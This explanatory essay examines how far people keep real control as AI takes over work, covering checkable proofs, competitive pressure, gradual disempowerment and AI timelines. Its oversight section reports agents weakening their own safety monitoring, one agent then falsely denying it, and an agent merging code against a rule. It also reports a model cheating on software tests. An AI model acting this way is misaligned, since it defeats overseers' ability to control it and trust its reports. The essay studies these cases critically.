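People have handed over more of the checking in mathematics than in any other field. Programs such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust the AI or follow the whole argument. Automatic checks also help developers train AI, because the AI can attempt many problems and learn from which answers pass. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this kind of training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm.

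On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

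For most of these problems, OpenAI's staff wrote one prompt and the model did the rest. Mathematicians had already specified much of the task when they stated the problems. A machine could check the proof code for about 325 manuscripts, but people would have to read the other 400 or so or write proof code for those too. The three withdrawals reflect only the errors found in a day, so we can't infer the overall error rate from them.

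Even with a checked proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and decide whether the answer matters. This is usually much less work than checking the proof.

If people approve work because it has passed a test, and the AI can pass the test without doing the work, they control it in name only. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A company can measure this risk by checking how often work that passes its tests later turns out to be wrong.

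AI does less well when there is no clear test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A design can presumably pass without being one that METR's staff would want to use.

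### Competition

A company may take people out of the process even when they still improve the work. Suppose a hotel asks two furniture companies for a quote. At one, a manager checks her AI agent's quote and sends it after four hours, while the other company's agent replies in two minutes. Her quotes contain fewer mistakes, but she will lose orders if hotels usually take the first reasonable offer.

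Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT Sloan School of Management, argues in his book *No One Works Here* that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on human involvement in decisions "that a machine could have made yesterday" (excerpted in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*). He limits this claim to decisions that may not need a person.

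If companies followed this advice only where AI decides better as well as faster, they would hand those decisions over to AI. But competition can reward speed even when the decisions are worse. One sign of this would be companies spending less time on checking while more errors reach customers. At the software company that doubled its output, the share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise. There is also no good evidence yet that dropping the human step makes a company more profitable.

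*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose power if most organisations made this choice. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, people would be less able to resist decisions that harmed them.

This could happen without any AI seeking power. Each organisation would replace people where AI was cheaper or better, and those that refused would fall behind. Losing influence in one area could also make it harder to keep in another. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers could spend their profits lobbying for laws that suited them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose control of their future.

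This would be nominal control across a whole society, in which people still owned shares and voted but had less and less effect on what happened. The argument plausibly describes the incentives, but it doesn't show how strong their effect would be. It depends on AI becoming competitive with people at nearly everything, and on governments failing to respond while they still need voters. A law requiring every company to keep a human check would remove much of the disadvantage of keeping one, though foreign competitors might ignore it.

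A fall in the share of national income going to wages would be one warning sign, though it can have other causes. According to an analysis by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, AI has had no significant effect on the American labour market so far (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). Unemployment hasn't risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate, but hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI has weakened.

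### When AI oversteps its instructions

The division of labour also stops holding when AI makes decisions that people have kept for themselves. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

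The two cases show that people can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did, and that monitoring is less useful if an agent can turn it down. Two cases are too few to show how often such cases occur.

In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) describes building an application called Whelk with a team of AI agents and no other people. In 108 days, the project accumulated 2,364 commits, or saved sets of changes, and about two-thirds listed an AI model as co-author. A written rule barred the agents from merging changes into the main code, but on 24 September an agent merged one.

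Four days later, Grazier enforced the rule with a server permission that now blocks agents from merging. No agent had merged a change by the time he wrote about it in November. His rule against adding comments to the code remained only a written instruction in a file, and agents added about 1,200 comments in seven weeks. He thinks agents follow a written rule until they find a good reason to make an exception, and that they can usually find one.

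Grazier also decides which task comes next, when a task is finished and how to answer an agent's questions. Agents sometimes suggest that he check less of their work, so he has forbidden such suggestions too. This makes him the bottleneck, which he considers right for software that people will trust with private data. He can work this way partly because no colleagues are waiting for him.

A permission works only for an action that a server can recognise, such as merging code, and only if the agent can't change the permission. Companies could measure how well their limits work by counting refused actions and comparing what agents report with independent logs. Frequent mismatches between the reports and the logs would mean that people had less control than you would expect from their instructions.

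### What keeps people involved

Some goals depend on a person's taste. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. An AI might have guessed this from the client's other jewellery, but the client would still decide whether the guess was right. This is a stronger reason to keep the furniture company's directors involved than to keep the manager involved, because an agent could ask the directors directly what they want to know.

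People also know things that nobody has written down. Epoch AI tested models on its own work and required them to gather context as an employee would. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. People lose some of this advantage whenever they record a meeting or give an agent access to old emails.

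Some information is available only in the physical world. The manager can visit a customer in the north and see that his showroom is half empty. Robots may eventually be able to do this. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated test of controlling two robot arms, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, though Hinchcliffe points out that success in a simulation is a long way from a fleet of working robots. An agent could also send the manager there, in which case she would still have work to do but the AI would be directing her.

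Liability can help people keep real control if the risk of paying for mistakes makes a company give its checkers enough time and information.

Finally, AI's abilities vary widely within a single job. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained model). McCrory says Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's O*NET catalogue. Somebody has to decide which tasks to give to the AI and do the rest.

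Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive, Lichtenberg reports. The arithmetic works if people spend no time on the AI's share, even to check it. But an employer may not want ten times as much work, and people who do only the remaining tenth may lose the practice they need to do it well.

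### How soon could this happen?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

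Others expect much faster automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottleneck. In RSI, AI develops better AI that can then improve itself further. He bases his argument on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed.

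OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people at the company set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release systems.

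METR's trend would support a fast timetable if it continued. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. But AI would still fail about half of the year-long tasks of the kind METR tests.

The disagreement depends largely on whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that people have to judge. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results, rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which suggests that some of it does. Epoch's tests of its own work suggest that agents still struggle when they have to find the context themselves. Both kinds of evidence are only a few weeks old for the newest models.

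People may get some warning before this division of labour changes. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI's ability had mostly improved continuously across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas. A company could still reorganise suddenly if a small improvement made a longer chain of AI steps the fastest way to work.

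The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone, the point when AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047. They answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics and freelance work, so some might now choose earlier dates.

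AI could take over specifying and checking in one occupation long before it did so in all of them. People could be left with only nominal control even sooner, because real control depends on having enough time, information and authority, and a company can take those away whether or not its AI works well.
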